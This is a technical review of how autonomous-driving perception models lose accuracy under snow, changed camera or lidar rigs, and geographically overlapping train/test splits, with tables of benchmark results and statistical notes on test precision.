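Measuring how snow affects a detector requires snowy and clear recordings that are otherwise alike. Tang and colleagues built such a dataset, CADC+, around Waterloo, Ontario. They paired 74 snowy drives with clear-weather drives by the same vehicle in the same period, on the same roads where possible. They trained a lidar detector on each half and tested each detector on both halves. The scores are 3D average precision for cars.

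| Trained on | Tested in clear weather | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Snow | 69.2 | 67.4 |

The clear-weather detector scored 9 points lower in snow than in clear weather. A detector trained on snow scored 67.4 there, so training on clear weather instead of snow accounts for only 3.2 points of the drop. The other 6 points reflect how much harder snowy scenes are, even with snowy training data. When Tang and colleagues also used the unlabelled frames of their recordings, a detector trained on an equal mixture of clear and snowy data came close to the best score in both conditions.

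Their 3.2-point difference measures the effect of snowy weather but leaves out most of the seasonal change, because the clear drives also took place in winter, with the same low sun and bare trees. For 21 of the 74 snowy drives, the researchers found no close match and chose a similar scene instead.

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports a much larger loss on the same snowy recordings. A car detector trained on KITTI's clear German scenes scored 6.8 on them, against 47.9 for one trained on the Canadian snow. The paper describes this as poor generalisation to snow. But the snowy recordings also came from a different country, with larger cars and a lidar with half as many beams. Tang and colleagues found only a small loss when they held those factors nearly constant, so snow probably explains only a small part of the 41-point gap.

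Detection can even be better in heavier snow. Yang and Bos sorted frames by the number of lidar points from falling snow, both in the Canadian recordings and in a new dataset from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowfall is heavier. Average precision rose with snowfall for all five detectors. Falling snow did impair detection in the Michigan data, where filtering out the flakes improved it by 6.7% on average. But cars in the snowier frames returned more lidar points, and the number of points on a car was the best predictor of whether a detector found it.

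Yang and Bos attribute the extra points to snow lying on the cars, which makes them bulkier and less mirror-like. The traffic data show only a correlation, but they also compared clean and snow-covered vehicles in a controlled study and found both effects. Their result compares heavy snow with light snow, not with clear weather. It also covers only cars, and pedestrians don't collect a thick layer of snow in the same way.

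The evidence from real snow is also narrow, because all three of these studies use the same snowy Canadian recordings, which come from three days of driving in and around one city. Snow is scarce even in GOOSE, a collection of outdoor scenes from all four seasons, where it appears in 14% of the images, according to *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics* (2025).

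### Camera detectors

For cameras, darkness seems to matter more than snow. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, an American dataset, and tested them on ACDC, a Swiss dataset of fog, rain, snow and night. Relative to clear American scenes, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 3% in fog, by 16% to 24% in snow, by 19% to 35% in rain and by 50% to 63% at night.

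The fog result is a reason to be cautious about the others. Fog almost certainly degrades camera images, so the foggy Swiss scenes were probably easier in some other way that hid the loss. The study has no detector trained on Swiss winter scenes, and both the country and the camera changed along with the weather.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. In snow, the detectors lost almost nothing on cars and 1% to 11% on pedestrians, but 45% to 66% on buses. The figure for buses is uncertain because the snowy test set contains only 68 of them, compared with 2,371 cars. Buses still make up a quarter of the mAP, which averages over four classes. The seasonal drop in mAP could therefore be large because of a few dozen buses, or small even though pedestrian detection got worse.

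*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detection in camera images and found that synthetic snow lowered mAP by 8.1 points and raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points. The share of false detections hardly changed. Missed drones are the more dangerous error for a system that must avoid other aircraft, because nothing in the output reveals them.

### Hidden lanes and outdated maps

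Snow can hide lane markings completely, whereas a snow-covered car is still visible. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) simulated German country roads in summer and under three depths of snow. The lane detector SCNN, trained on summer scenes, had an accuracy of 0.92 in summer, 0.56 in light snow that left the markings visible, and 0.04 on fully covered roads. Another detector, UFLD, fell only from 0.82 in summer to 0.62 on fully covered roads. With no markings in view, it must have inferred the lane from the surroundings or from where lanes usually lie in the image.

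Training on snow brought SCNN's accuracy back to between 0.75 and 0.85 on fully covered roads. This accuracy counts points within five pixels of the true line in the image. On a 3D measure, however, the winter-trained SCNN reached at most 0.28 on any depth of snow, compared with 0.94 for the summer-trained SCNN in summer.

Gamerdinger and colleagues got better 3D results by detecting roadside posts, which snow doesn't hide. German country roads have these posts at a standard distance from the lane edge, so a program that finds them can calculate where the lane must be. With this method, the best detectors reached a 3D accuracy of about 0.74 on fully snow-covered roads. The method only works where such posts exist and follow the same standard.

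A stored map can also work less well in a different season. Boxan and colleagues built a lidar map of a forest route in January and used it to locate a robot on later drives. Drift, the position error as a share of the distance travelled, was 3.8% on the January drive itself, 11.7% in June and 46.5% in October. The October result was much worse than the 3.7% drift from using wheel and motion sensors without a map that month.

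Boxan and colleagues attribute the loss to snowbanks, which the map recorded as part of the landscape. But in August, long after the snow had gone, the same map gave a drift of only 4.0%. The loss doesn't simply grow with the difference between seasons, and a successful August test would have given false confidence about October. A camera-based method had a drift of only 0.9% in October but failed on a night drive in November.

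### Waymo's preparation for winter

Commercial operators have far more winter data than any of these studies. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It divides winter roads into types such as icy, slushy, well ploughed and marked by tyre tracks. It also describes heated, self-cleaning sensors, and software that tells snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart and adjusts speed and braking to the grip.

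Waymo says it validates the system on public roads, including those of Detroit, Denver and Washington, as well as on closed courses and in simulation. It uses closed courses for extreme situations such as losing traction on ice, and simulation for rare events such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.

The account contains no detection scores, intervention rates or crash rates for snow, and no comparison with the same system in dry weather. It doesn't give the number of snowy miles the cars drove without a human at the wheel, or a breakdown of the miles by road type. "Tens of thousands" of miles is at most a thousandth of the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles that Waymo reports overall. The company promises clear guidelines on when its cars will operate in local conditions, but doesn't state how much snow or ice would keep them off the road.

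## How much is lost when the cameras or lidars change?

Moving the sensors can sharply reduce accuracy, even if the streets, traffic and weather stay the same. In a simulation by engineers at Mercedes-Benz, lowering a car's cameras by half a metre and moving them closer together cut one detector's mAP from 52.7 to 17.3. Another detector lost only 7.8 points. Carmakers face this shift whenever they move software from one car model to another, because an SUV and a small car can't have their cameras at the same height.

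### How a camera detector judges distance

A single image doesn't record distance, so a detector has to infer it from cues, most of which depend on the sensor rig. One is the point where an object touches the road. Lowering the camera moves that point closer to the horizon, so the object seems farther away, as in the earlier example of the 10-metre error.

Tilting the camera has a similar effect. In that example, the camera was level and 1.6 m above the road. The horizon was at the centre of the image, and a tyre 40 m away appeared 40 pixels below it. If the camera points down by half a degree, the tyre appears only 31 pixels below the centre, and a model that assumes a level camera would place it 51 m away.

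Camera height also affects how quickly distance grows from one row of pixels to the next. At 40 m, one row covers about 1 m of road for a camera 1.6 m up, but about 1.5 m for a camera 1.1 m up. *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector trained at one height overfits to this rate of change.

Apparent size is another cue to distance. An object of size S at distance d covers about f·S/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A car 1.5 m high and 30 m away covers 104 pixels at a focal length of 2,070, but 89 pixels at 1,780. A model that learned sizes at the longer focal length would estimate that the car is 35 m away when it is seen at the shorter one.

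In *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how sensitive DETR3D, an earlier camera detector, was to changes in focal length. They trained it on Waymo images with a focal length of 2,070 pixels and tested it on images digitally zoomed to other focal lengths. The scores are mAP under a rule that tolerates some error in distance.

| Focal length of test images | 1,500 | 1,780 | 2,070 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
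|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.6 | 12.5 | 57.7 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 2.1 |

A focal length 14% shorter than in training removed more than three quarters of the score, although the scenes were the same.

Focal length also explains a failure between two datasets from the same city, Karlsruhe. KITTI has a focal length of 707 pixels and its successor, KITTI-360, has one of 552. DETR3D scored 3.2 on KITTI when trained on KITTI-360 and 24.5 when trained on KITTI. When Zheng and colleagues resized all images to a common focal length before training and testing, the KITTI-360 model scored 34.6 on KITTI and the KITTI model scored 31.0. The detector could now benefit from KITTI-360's training set, which has 13 times as many images.

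Resizing requires no new recordings or labels, but it works better for some detectors than others. It raised the average score of a DETR3D model trained on nuScenes from 0.7 to 23.0 across five other datasets. A comparable correction for BEVDet, which estimates depth explicitly, raised its average only from 0.1 to 2.2. BEVDet's depth estimates were then correct, but it placed objects at the wrong height, partly because the datasets measure height from different origins.

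### The same streets from lower cameras

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamShift, a dataset made in the driving simulator CARLA in which only the camera setup changes. Two sets of six cameras with identical lenses record at the same time from the same simulated car. One set is placed as it would be on an SUV. The other is placed as it would be on a small car, with the cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together, and the left and right cameras 20 cm closer together.

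The dataset has 700 training scenes and 150 test scenes. Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on each rig and tested them on both. They used the nuScenes scoring rule, which matches boxes to objects by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, so a misjudged position directly lowers the score. The table gives results on the low cameras.

| Detector | mAP, trained on low cameras | mAP, trained on high cameras | Position error, trained on low (m) | Position error, trained on high (m) |
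|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The average loss was 18.5 points on the low cameras, slightly more in the opposite direction, and 19.6 points over both directions. The position errors understate the problem because they include only detections within two metres of a real object.

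Low cameras are also somewhat worse for detection in general, because nearby cars block more of the view. Even when trained and tested on the same rig, the detectors scored about 3 points lower with the low cameras than with the high ones.

### Why some designs cope better

All six detectors use the calibration, which gives each camera's position and angle, so they had the correct geometry of the new rig. But most still relied on patterns learned from the old one.

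BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid. For each cell, it calculates where that part of the scene should appear in each image and collects the image features from there. Moving a camera changes this calculation but not the grid. BEVDet starts from the images instead. It estimates the depth of each part of an image and places the features on the grid at that depth, so an error in depth puts them in the wrong cell.

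DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR start from a list of candidate objects instead of a grid, and successive layers of the network adjust each candidate's position. Embacher and colleagues think these adjustments overfit to the training rig. PETR also adds encoded 3D positions to the image features, which they believe makes the overfitting worse.

One comparison suggests that the grid matters. DETR3D and BEVFormer both use the calibration to look up image features, but DETR3D lost 16.4 points while BEVFormer-S, the version without past frames, lost 7.8. However, the researchers didn't test this explanation by changing one component at a time. The BEVFormer models and DETR3D also used larger images than the other three models, which may have affected the ranking. Using past frames didn't help either design, since StreamPETR lost more than PETR and the full BEVFormer lost more than BEVFormer-S.

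### Redrawing the training images

A developer who already has labelled recordings from an SUV would prefer not to collect and label everything again for a small car. Embacher and colleagues therefore converted the old images to the new viewpoint:

1. For each scene, train a neural radiance field, a network that learns the scene's shape and colours from its images and can draw it from other positions. The labelled boxes are used to model moving objects separately from the background.
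2. Draw the scene from the original camera positions and compare the result with the recordings to check its quality.
3. Draw it from the new camera positions.
4. Train the detector on the new images with the existing labels.

Training the scene network took about 1.5 hours per scene, or roughly 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. The average gap to a detector trained on the low cameras shrank from 18.5 to 7.8 points, but BEVDet gained almost nothing. The last column shows how much each detector lost when trained on redrawn images from the original high viewpoint and tested on ordinary images from the same viewpoint.

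| Detector | Gap before repair | Gap after repair | Loss from redrawing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 16.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| PETR | 28.7 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| StreamPETR | 35.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| BEVDet | 12.5 | 12.4 | 19.6 |
| BEVFormer-S | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| BEVFormer | 10.3 | 9.0 | 4.9 |

Redrawing the images without changing the viewpoint lowered BEVDet's score by 19.6 points. BEVDet therefore probably failed because it overfits to flaws in the redrawn images, which cancels the benefit of the corrected viewpoint. Its position error did improve, from 1.05 to 0.77 m. Imperfect images also seem to explain much of the remaining gap for the other detectors, so better rendering could narrow it further.

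The BEVFormer models gained less than 2 points, so redrawing a whole dataset may not be worth the effort for a developer who already uses one. All of these results come from simulated images, and Embacher and colleagues leave real bad-weather recordings to future work.

Kuang and colleagues combine redrawing with a change to the detector. They train it on images redrawn for many random rigs and give it extra information about each pixel, including the distance at which the pixel's line of sight meets the ground. The detector can then use a new rig's geometry instead of assuming the old one's.

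### Fourteen rigs and a distance between them

CamShift compares only two rigs. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology rendered the same 115 simulated scenes with 14 rigs for *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026). These include a sports car with four wide-angle cameras, a fire engine with nine cameras and a heavy goods vehicle. Five of the rigs are variants of one SUV rig and differ from it only in the cameras' position, orientation, field of view or number.

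The researchers trained four detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. Three of them, BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR, failed almost completely when the field of view changed. This fits the earlier result on focal length, because widening the view from 65° to 90° at the same image width shortens the focal length by 36%, far more than the 14% change that ruined DETR3D's score.

Bader and colleagues also propose a number for how different two rigs are, the Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD), which requires only their calibration data. The calculation has three steps:

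1. For each camera in rig A and each camera in rig B, compute a cost: C = λt × distance between them + λr × difference in orientation + λf × difference in field of view.
2. Pair the cameras so that the average cost is as low as possible, and call this average M.
3. Add a penalty for the number of cameras: RigCD = α × M + (1 − α) × |NA − NB| / max(NA, NB), where NA and NB are the numbers of cameras.

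Multiplying RigCD by a constant K gives the predicted loss as a share of the original mAP. The researchers fitted λ, α and K for each detector to the measured losses between the SUV rig and its variants.

For example, the SUV rig with eight 65° cameras has a variant with eight 90° cameras in the same positions, so each camera pairs with its counterpart and differs only by 25° in field of view. For BEVDet, λf is 0.227 and α is 0.679, so M = 0.227 × 25 = 5.68 and RigCD = 0.679 × 5.68 = 3.85. With K = 0.232, the predicted loss is 0.89, or 89% of the original score. The paper doesn't state the unit for angles, but degrees fit the observed collapse, whereas radians would give a predicted loss of less than 2%.

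The weights for camera position and field of view aren't directly comparable, because the first applies per metre and the second per degree. Bader and colleagues nonetheless conclude that position is the main cause of losses because its weight is the largest, at 2.43 for BEVDet. In their ablation, which is more informative, removing position from the formula barely changed its agreement with the measured losses for BEVDet and BEVFusion, while removing field of view roughly halved it. For PETR, position was the most important factor.

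They tested the formula on rigs they hadn't used to fit it. They compared the predicted and measured losses between these rigs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Detector | Fitted for this detector | Fitted for all four together |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| BEVFusion | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| PETR | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.10 | 0.59 |

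A correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 means, very roughly, that the formula puts three or four out of five pairs of moves in the right order. The formula may have failed on Fast-BEV because of the fitting, since K and the three λ weights all came out at exactly 1.000, as if the procedure had never moved them from their starting values. The formula did much better on Fast-BEV with the shared weights, which supports this explanation.

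CamShift provides a rough independent check of the formula. With the fitted weights, the formula predicts that moving every camera by 50 cm causes a loss of 19% for BEVDet and 32% for PETR. In CamShift, where the cameras also moved closer together, the detectors lost 33% and 68% of their scores on the high cameras. The formula ranks the two detectors correctly but underestimates both losses, which agrees with the researchers' view that it ranks difficulty better than it predicts mAP.

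Bader and colleagues also measure each loss against the detector's score on its old rig, not against the score of a detector trained on the new rig. Detectors therefore appear to transfer badly to a rig that is harder for every detector.

Training on a mixture of rigs improved the average transfer result but didn't beat the best single training rigs. The researchers trained BEVFusion on six rigs, with the same total amount of data as for a single rig, and tested it on three others. It scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than detectors trained on the test rigs themselves.

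All of these conclusions come from tests of weak detectors. Even on their own rigs, BEVFusion, BEVDet and PETR averaged an mAP of 15 to 16, and Fast-BEV reached 9, compared with 42 to 63 for the detectors in CamShift. One reason is probably that there were only 80 scenes for training and validation combined. At such low scores, a drop of one or two points is a large relative loss, and well-trained detectors might rank the rigs differently.

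### How many laser points reach an object

Moving a lidar changes how many points land on each object and on which sides, but it doesn't create the same ambiguity as moving a camera, because lidars measure distance directly. A spinning lidar sends out a vertical fan of beams. The number of points on a car is the number of beams that hit it multiplied by the number of pulses each beam lands on it.

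A car 1.5 m high and 50 m away spans about 1.7° vertically. A 16-beam lidar with 2° between beams hits it with one beam or none. A 32-beam lidar with 1° between beams hits it with one or two. At twice the distance, the car spans half the angle both vertically and horizontally, so it receives about a quarter of the points.

The advertised number of beams can therefore be misleading. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) put four lidars in turn on the same roadside stand and had the same types of vehicles pass at a controlled speed. The 80-beam and 128-beam models gave similar results because their downward beams have nearly the same layout, and most of the 128-beam model's extra coverage is above the horizon. Both models concentrate their beams where road users are likely to be. If the 80 beams had been evenly spaced, only about a third as many would have hit the target. Raising the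 stand from 1.5 to 2.5 m also changed which lidar did better at close range. The sensors in this study were fixed, but the same geometry applies on a vehicle.

### Fewer beams

In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar (2024) isolated the effect of beam count by deleting beams from KITTI's 64-beam recordings, so the streets, cars and labels stayed the same. The table gives 3D average precision for one detector, PV-RCNN, when tested with 16 beams.

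| Training data | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 54.1 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| 64 beams, with beams randomly removed | 71.6 | 51.6 | 46.3 |
| 16 beams | 72.7 | 53.1 | 49.8 |

With 32 beams, the unmodified 64-beam detector lost only 4 points on cars and did slightly better on pedestrians than a detector trained on 32 beams. With 16 beams, it lost 19 points on cars and about half its score on pedestrians and cyclists.

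Eskandar attributes the loss to empty voxels. Voxels are the small boxes into which many detectors divide space, and a lidar with fewer beams leaves more of them empty than in the training data. Taller voxels reduce this difference, and in most tests they improved results on sparser data. A simpler remedy is to remove half or three quarters of the beams from some of the training scans. This recovered nearly all of the loss, but the test was favourable because the removed beams exactly matched the difference between the training and test data. A real replacement lidar may also have a different vertical field of view, which Eskandar found much harder to overcome.

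Detectors handle added beams better than removed ones. Those trained on 16-beam data scored higher on 64-beam data than on 16-beam data, and most came close to detectors trained on 64-beam data. A supplier's upgrade to a denser lidar is therefore less risky than a cheaper replacement with fewer beams, at least if the scan pattern is otherwise similar.

### Lidars in other places

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that included a test of lidar detectors on sensor placements that weren't in their training data. The data were simulated. The organisers' baseline detector reached an mAP of 60.5, and the winning entry reached 78.4.

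One team reported that the baseline scored 87.9 on fixed sensor placements and 63.0 on varied ones, a drop of about 25 points. The team's own detector scored 90.4 and 74.6, a drop of about 16. The team combined successive lidar sweeps, trained on a mixture of placements and averaged several predictions for each scene. Some of the remaining drop may occur because the new placements are worse for any detector. Checking this would require results from detectors trained on each new placement, which these figures don't include.

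Another team added its changes one at a time. Combining sweeps raised the score from 60.5 to 72.9, and then mixing placements raised it to 74.3. Most of the gain therefore came from denser input, which helps detection in general. The winners addressed placement more directly. Within 30 m, their detector represented each small group of points by its local shape instead of its absolute coordinates, so it couldn't rely on where objects usually appeared relative to the old sensor.

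The loss was smaller in a test with real vehicles. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses recordings from a robotaxi and an autonomous bus in the same region of Japan, labelled by the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on its roof and several 16-beam units around it. The bus has 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at its front, rear and front corners, because a roof unit would leave large blind spots beside such a tall vehicle. On the bus's data, a detector trained on the taxi's data scored 53.1, while one trained on the bus's own data scored 62.0.

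This 9-point loss may not be entirely due to the sensors. The taxi-trained detector and one trained on both vehicles, which scored 64.5 overall, were almost equal on trucks and pedestrians and 3 points apart on cars. On buses, they scored 36.4 and 86.6, a difference that accounts for 10 of the 11.4 points between their overall scores. The taxi-trained detector also scored only 49.7 on buses in the taxi's own data, so the taxi recordings may have contained too few useful examples of buses.

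A small amount of labelled data from the bus recovered most of the loss. Further training on 10% of the bus's labelled data, at most about 1,300 frames, raised the taxi-trained detector's score from 53.1 to 61.8. With 20%, it reached 62.9 and scored higher than the detector trained only on the bus's data. Training on data from both vehicles together also improved results on each of them. Mixing camera rigs did not have this effect, but in that experiment data from the other rigs replaced some of the original data instead of adding to it.

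Tanaka and colleagues also tried to avoid new labels by using a larger model's predictions on the bus recordings as labels. The overall score fell slightly, to 52.0. Bus detection improved by 4 points, but pedestrian detection got worse by more than 6.

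## Why do ordinary test sets miss these losses?

An ordinary test set comes from the same recordings as the training data. A team drives a few cars around a few cities, cuts the recordings into short scenes and sets some aside for testing. Whether the team picks those scenes at random or by date, the training and test scenes usually share streets, seasons and a sensor rig. The test therefore measures in-domain accuracy, and some of that accuracy can come from the model memorizing the streets.

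The effect is clearest in online mapping, where a model uses the car's current sensor readings to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it. Unlike vehicles, these features stay in the same place from one visit to the next.

### Testing on known streets

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, another widely used dataset, which covers six American cities, 41.9% did. Both datasets are split by time, which suits object detection because it keeps the same vehicle in the same position from appearing in both the training and test sets. But a mapping model can score well by recognising a building or a traffic sign and reproducing the map it learned there.

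Lilja and colleagues then drew new boundaries by hand and retrained existing models on two kinds of geographically separate splits. In the "near" split, the training and test samples come from different parts of the same cities, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. The "far" split holds out whole cities. Because nuScenes covers only Boston and Singapore, its far split holds out districts of Singapore instead.

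The table gives the results for MapTRv2, a camera-based model. For maps, mAP matches predicted and true lines by the distance between them, with limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

| Split | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Near: new streets | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Far: new cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The near split lowered mAP by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2 across the models tested. Adding a lidar didn't prevent the loss. The smaller drop on Argoverse 2 may be due to its greater variety, since it covers about 17 km² compared with 5 km² for nuScenes. On Argoverse 2, moving to new cities lowered mAP further, by about as much as moving to new streets had.

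An ordinary test set can include the conditions where a model fails, but in too few samples to lower the average score much. In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) sorted the 6,019 validation samples of the original nuScenes split by how much they overlapped with the training area. Their model scored 87.2 on the 5,295 samples inside that area and 54.0 on the 283 outside it. The overall score was still 84.4 because fewer than 5% of the samples showed new streets. This model is unusually prone to such a gap because it also uses aerial photographs, and the photograph of a given street is the same in training and testing.

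### Misleading design choices

The overlap can also mislead developers who rely on the original split into labeling more frames of streets they already have, instead of adding data from other streets. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the near split. Adding about a fifth more data from other streets raised the near score by 2.5 points.

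Other design choices also performed differently on the near split. MapTRv2 reported a gain of 3.2 points on nuScenes from teaching the model to estimate depth as an extra task. With the near split, Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain on nuScenes and none at all on Argoverse 2. The method that had seemed best for converting camera images into an overhead view also lost its lead on nuScenes, though the differences were small.

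The ranking of complete models stayed largely the same, but the original split can make a large improvement look small. *MapLightning*, by Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), introduces a mapping model that beat an older one, MapTracker, by 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split. On the near split, it led by 7.8 points (35.3 to 27.5).

### Known places and familiar road shapes

Testing a model on separate streets can lower its accuracy for two reasons. The locations are new to the model, and the roads may have shapes that were rare in its training data. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026) tried to measure these effects separately in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*. They divided the validation samples of the original nuScenes split into those within 5 metres of a training sample and those farther away. They then selected samples from each group so that both selections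 had road layouts equally similar to those in the training data.

In this matched comparison, MapTRv2's median error in the shape of the lines was 25% higher at the more distant places. Without matching, when the model was retrained on two geographically separate splits, its median error was 67% and 110% higher than on the original split. Unfamiliar road shapes therefore probably explain much of the loss. But the 25% probably understates the role of memory, because a test sample 10 metres from a training sample still shows mostly the same street.

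### Planners and object detectors

A cleaner test of memory compares two models on the same scenes. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, ran this test on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which models plan a car's path for the next four seconds. In NAVSIM's original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each planner once on that split and once on a geographically separate one, then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen.

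The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, after training on the separate split. A planner without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. The planner DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where the original training data included a drive past the same place, and only 0.7 points elsewhere. More seriously, the share of scenes in which it scored zero almost doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6%, which its average loss of 6.1 points doesn't show.

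DiffusionDrive also draws a map, and about 65% of the mapped area was hidden from the cameras. The version trained on the original split drew the road there almost as accurately as in the visible area, with an IoU of 0.65 versus 0.66. The version trained on separate streets reached 0.48 in the hidden area and 0.54 in the visible one. Since the model uses only the current frame, the original version most plausibly drew the hidden road from memory of earlier drives.

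In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed the camera images from a planner called DrivoR and gave it stored information from earlier drives at the same location. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. A planner can therefore do well on this benchmark without seeing the current traffic.

However, Löwens and colleagues argue that the normal DrivoR doesn't depend on places memorised during training. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data, its Pittsburgh score on a newer version of the benchmark rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other planners on the original version, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one in the other cities. The newer version adds computer-drawn scenes in which the car starts away from the recorded path, so remembering that path may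 help less. DrivoR also lost 3.4 points on the separate split of recorded scenes, so memory seems to matter at least in those scenes.

Object detection should be less affected by overlap because knowing a street doesn't reveal where today's cars are. *Polymap* (2025) states that overlap has no impact on detection, while Zheng and colleagues call it less problematic and keep the original nuScenes split for their detection tests. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. When Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive, which does both mapping and detection, on a separate split of nuScenes, its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3 and its detection score from 41.8 to 32.8. The test scenes changed too, so harder streets may explain some of the 9 points lost in detection. The loss of familiar backgrounds, which may make objects easier to pick out, could also have contributed.

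### Separate splits in current practice

Some mapping researchers now treat the separate split as the main test. Zheng and colleagues use the near split by default, and Lengerer and colleagues use a similar one as their primary benchmark. *D2HDMap* (2026) also uses a separate split. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset whose test scenes are at least 50 metres from the rest, and withholds the maps of the test areas. But *Polymap* reported in November 2025 that most mapping methods still used the original nuScenes split. NAVSIM's original split was still the standard for planners a year later.

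A geographic split tests only a change of place. The near split of nuScenes is designed to keep the same mix of weather and time of day in every set, and the sensor rig is the same throughout. Measuring the loss in winter or on a new vehicle requires holding out the winter recordings or that vehicle's data.

Adding errors to calibration data can't replace testing on a new camera rig. Zheng and colleagues added errors to the recorded camera positions and angles but left the images unchanged. MapTRv2 dropped from 26.7 to 7.5 under the largest position errors, while MapLightning was unaffected because it doesn't use that data. But moving a camera would also change the images, and MapLightning would have no calibration data to correct for the change.

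### How much a thousand scenes can show

Even when training and test data come from separate streets, a test score is less precise than the number of samples suggests. A car waiting at a junction produces many nearly identical samples, and Lilja and colleagues found 1,398 of them in a 60-metre square in Argoverse 2. Scenes from the same city also have similar road design, traffic and light.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If n scene scores are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every city contributes m scenes and the scores of any two scenes from the same city have correlation r, each score also varies together with m − 1 others. The variance of the average becomes

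σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent scenes that would estimate the average equally well.

Argoverse 2 has 1,000 scenes from six cities, or about 167 per city if they were evenly divided. With an assumed r of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 166 × 0.05 = 9.3, so the 1,000 scenes count as about 107 independent scenes. If individual scene scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, the standard error of the average is 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 if all 1,000 scenes were independent. The actual split is uneven, with Miami and Pittsburgh each supplying 35% of the data. If the other four cities share the rest equally, the 1,000 scenes count as only about 70.

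More recordings from the same cities hardly help. Ten thousand scenes divided evenly among the six cities would count as 119 independent scenes, and adding more could never raise that above 6/0.05 = 120. A thousand scenes spread over 60 cities would count as about 560. The formula is exact for averages over scenes, such as the share of scenes with a missed pedestrian, but only approximate for mAP.

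Poh and colleagues account for some of this correlation with a bootstrap over whole drives. They draw drives at random, with replacement, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This allows for similar scenes within a drive, but all the drives still come from the same four cities, so the range doesn't show how much the score would change in a fifth city.

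### Predicting the score in a seventh city

A developer preparing to enter a new city needs a range for that city, which is wider than the range for the average. Suppose the developer trains a model on five cities, tests it on the sixth, and repeats this until every city has served as the test. The scores are 44, 48, 50, 50, 52 and 56, so their mean is 50 and their standard deviation s is 4. A 95% prediction interval for one more city is

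mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of cities. The 1 under the root stands for the new city's own variation, and 1/k for the uncertainty in the mean. The factor t allows for estimating s from so few scores and is 2.57 for six cities. The result is 2.57 × 4 × 1.08, or about 11 points, so the developer should expect a score between 39 and 61.

The 95% confidence interval for the average city is about 50 ± 4 points, which would greatly understate the risk if quoted for the next city. Testing 20 cities would narrow the prediction interval to about ±8.6 points, but it can't shrink below ±7.8 while the standard deviation between cities is 4. For a stratum with data from only three cities, the interval would be about ±20.

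The standard deviation of 4 is also an assumption, though a plausible one. MapTRv2's three far scores on Argoverse 2 were 48.8 in Pittsburgh, 47.2 in Miami and 40.5 in the other four cities combined, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4. But this estimate uses only three scores, and combining four cities probably evens out some of the differences between those cities.

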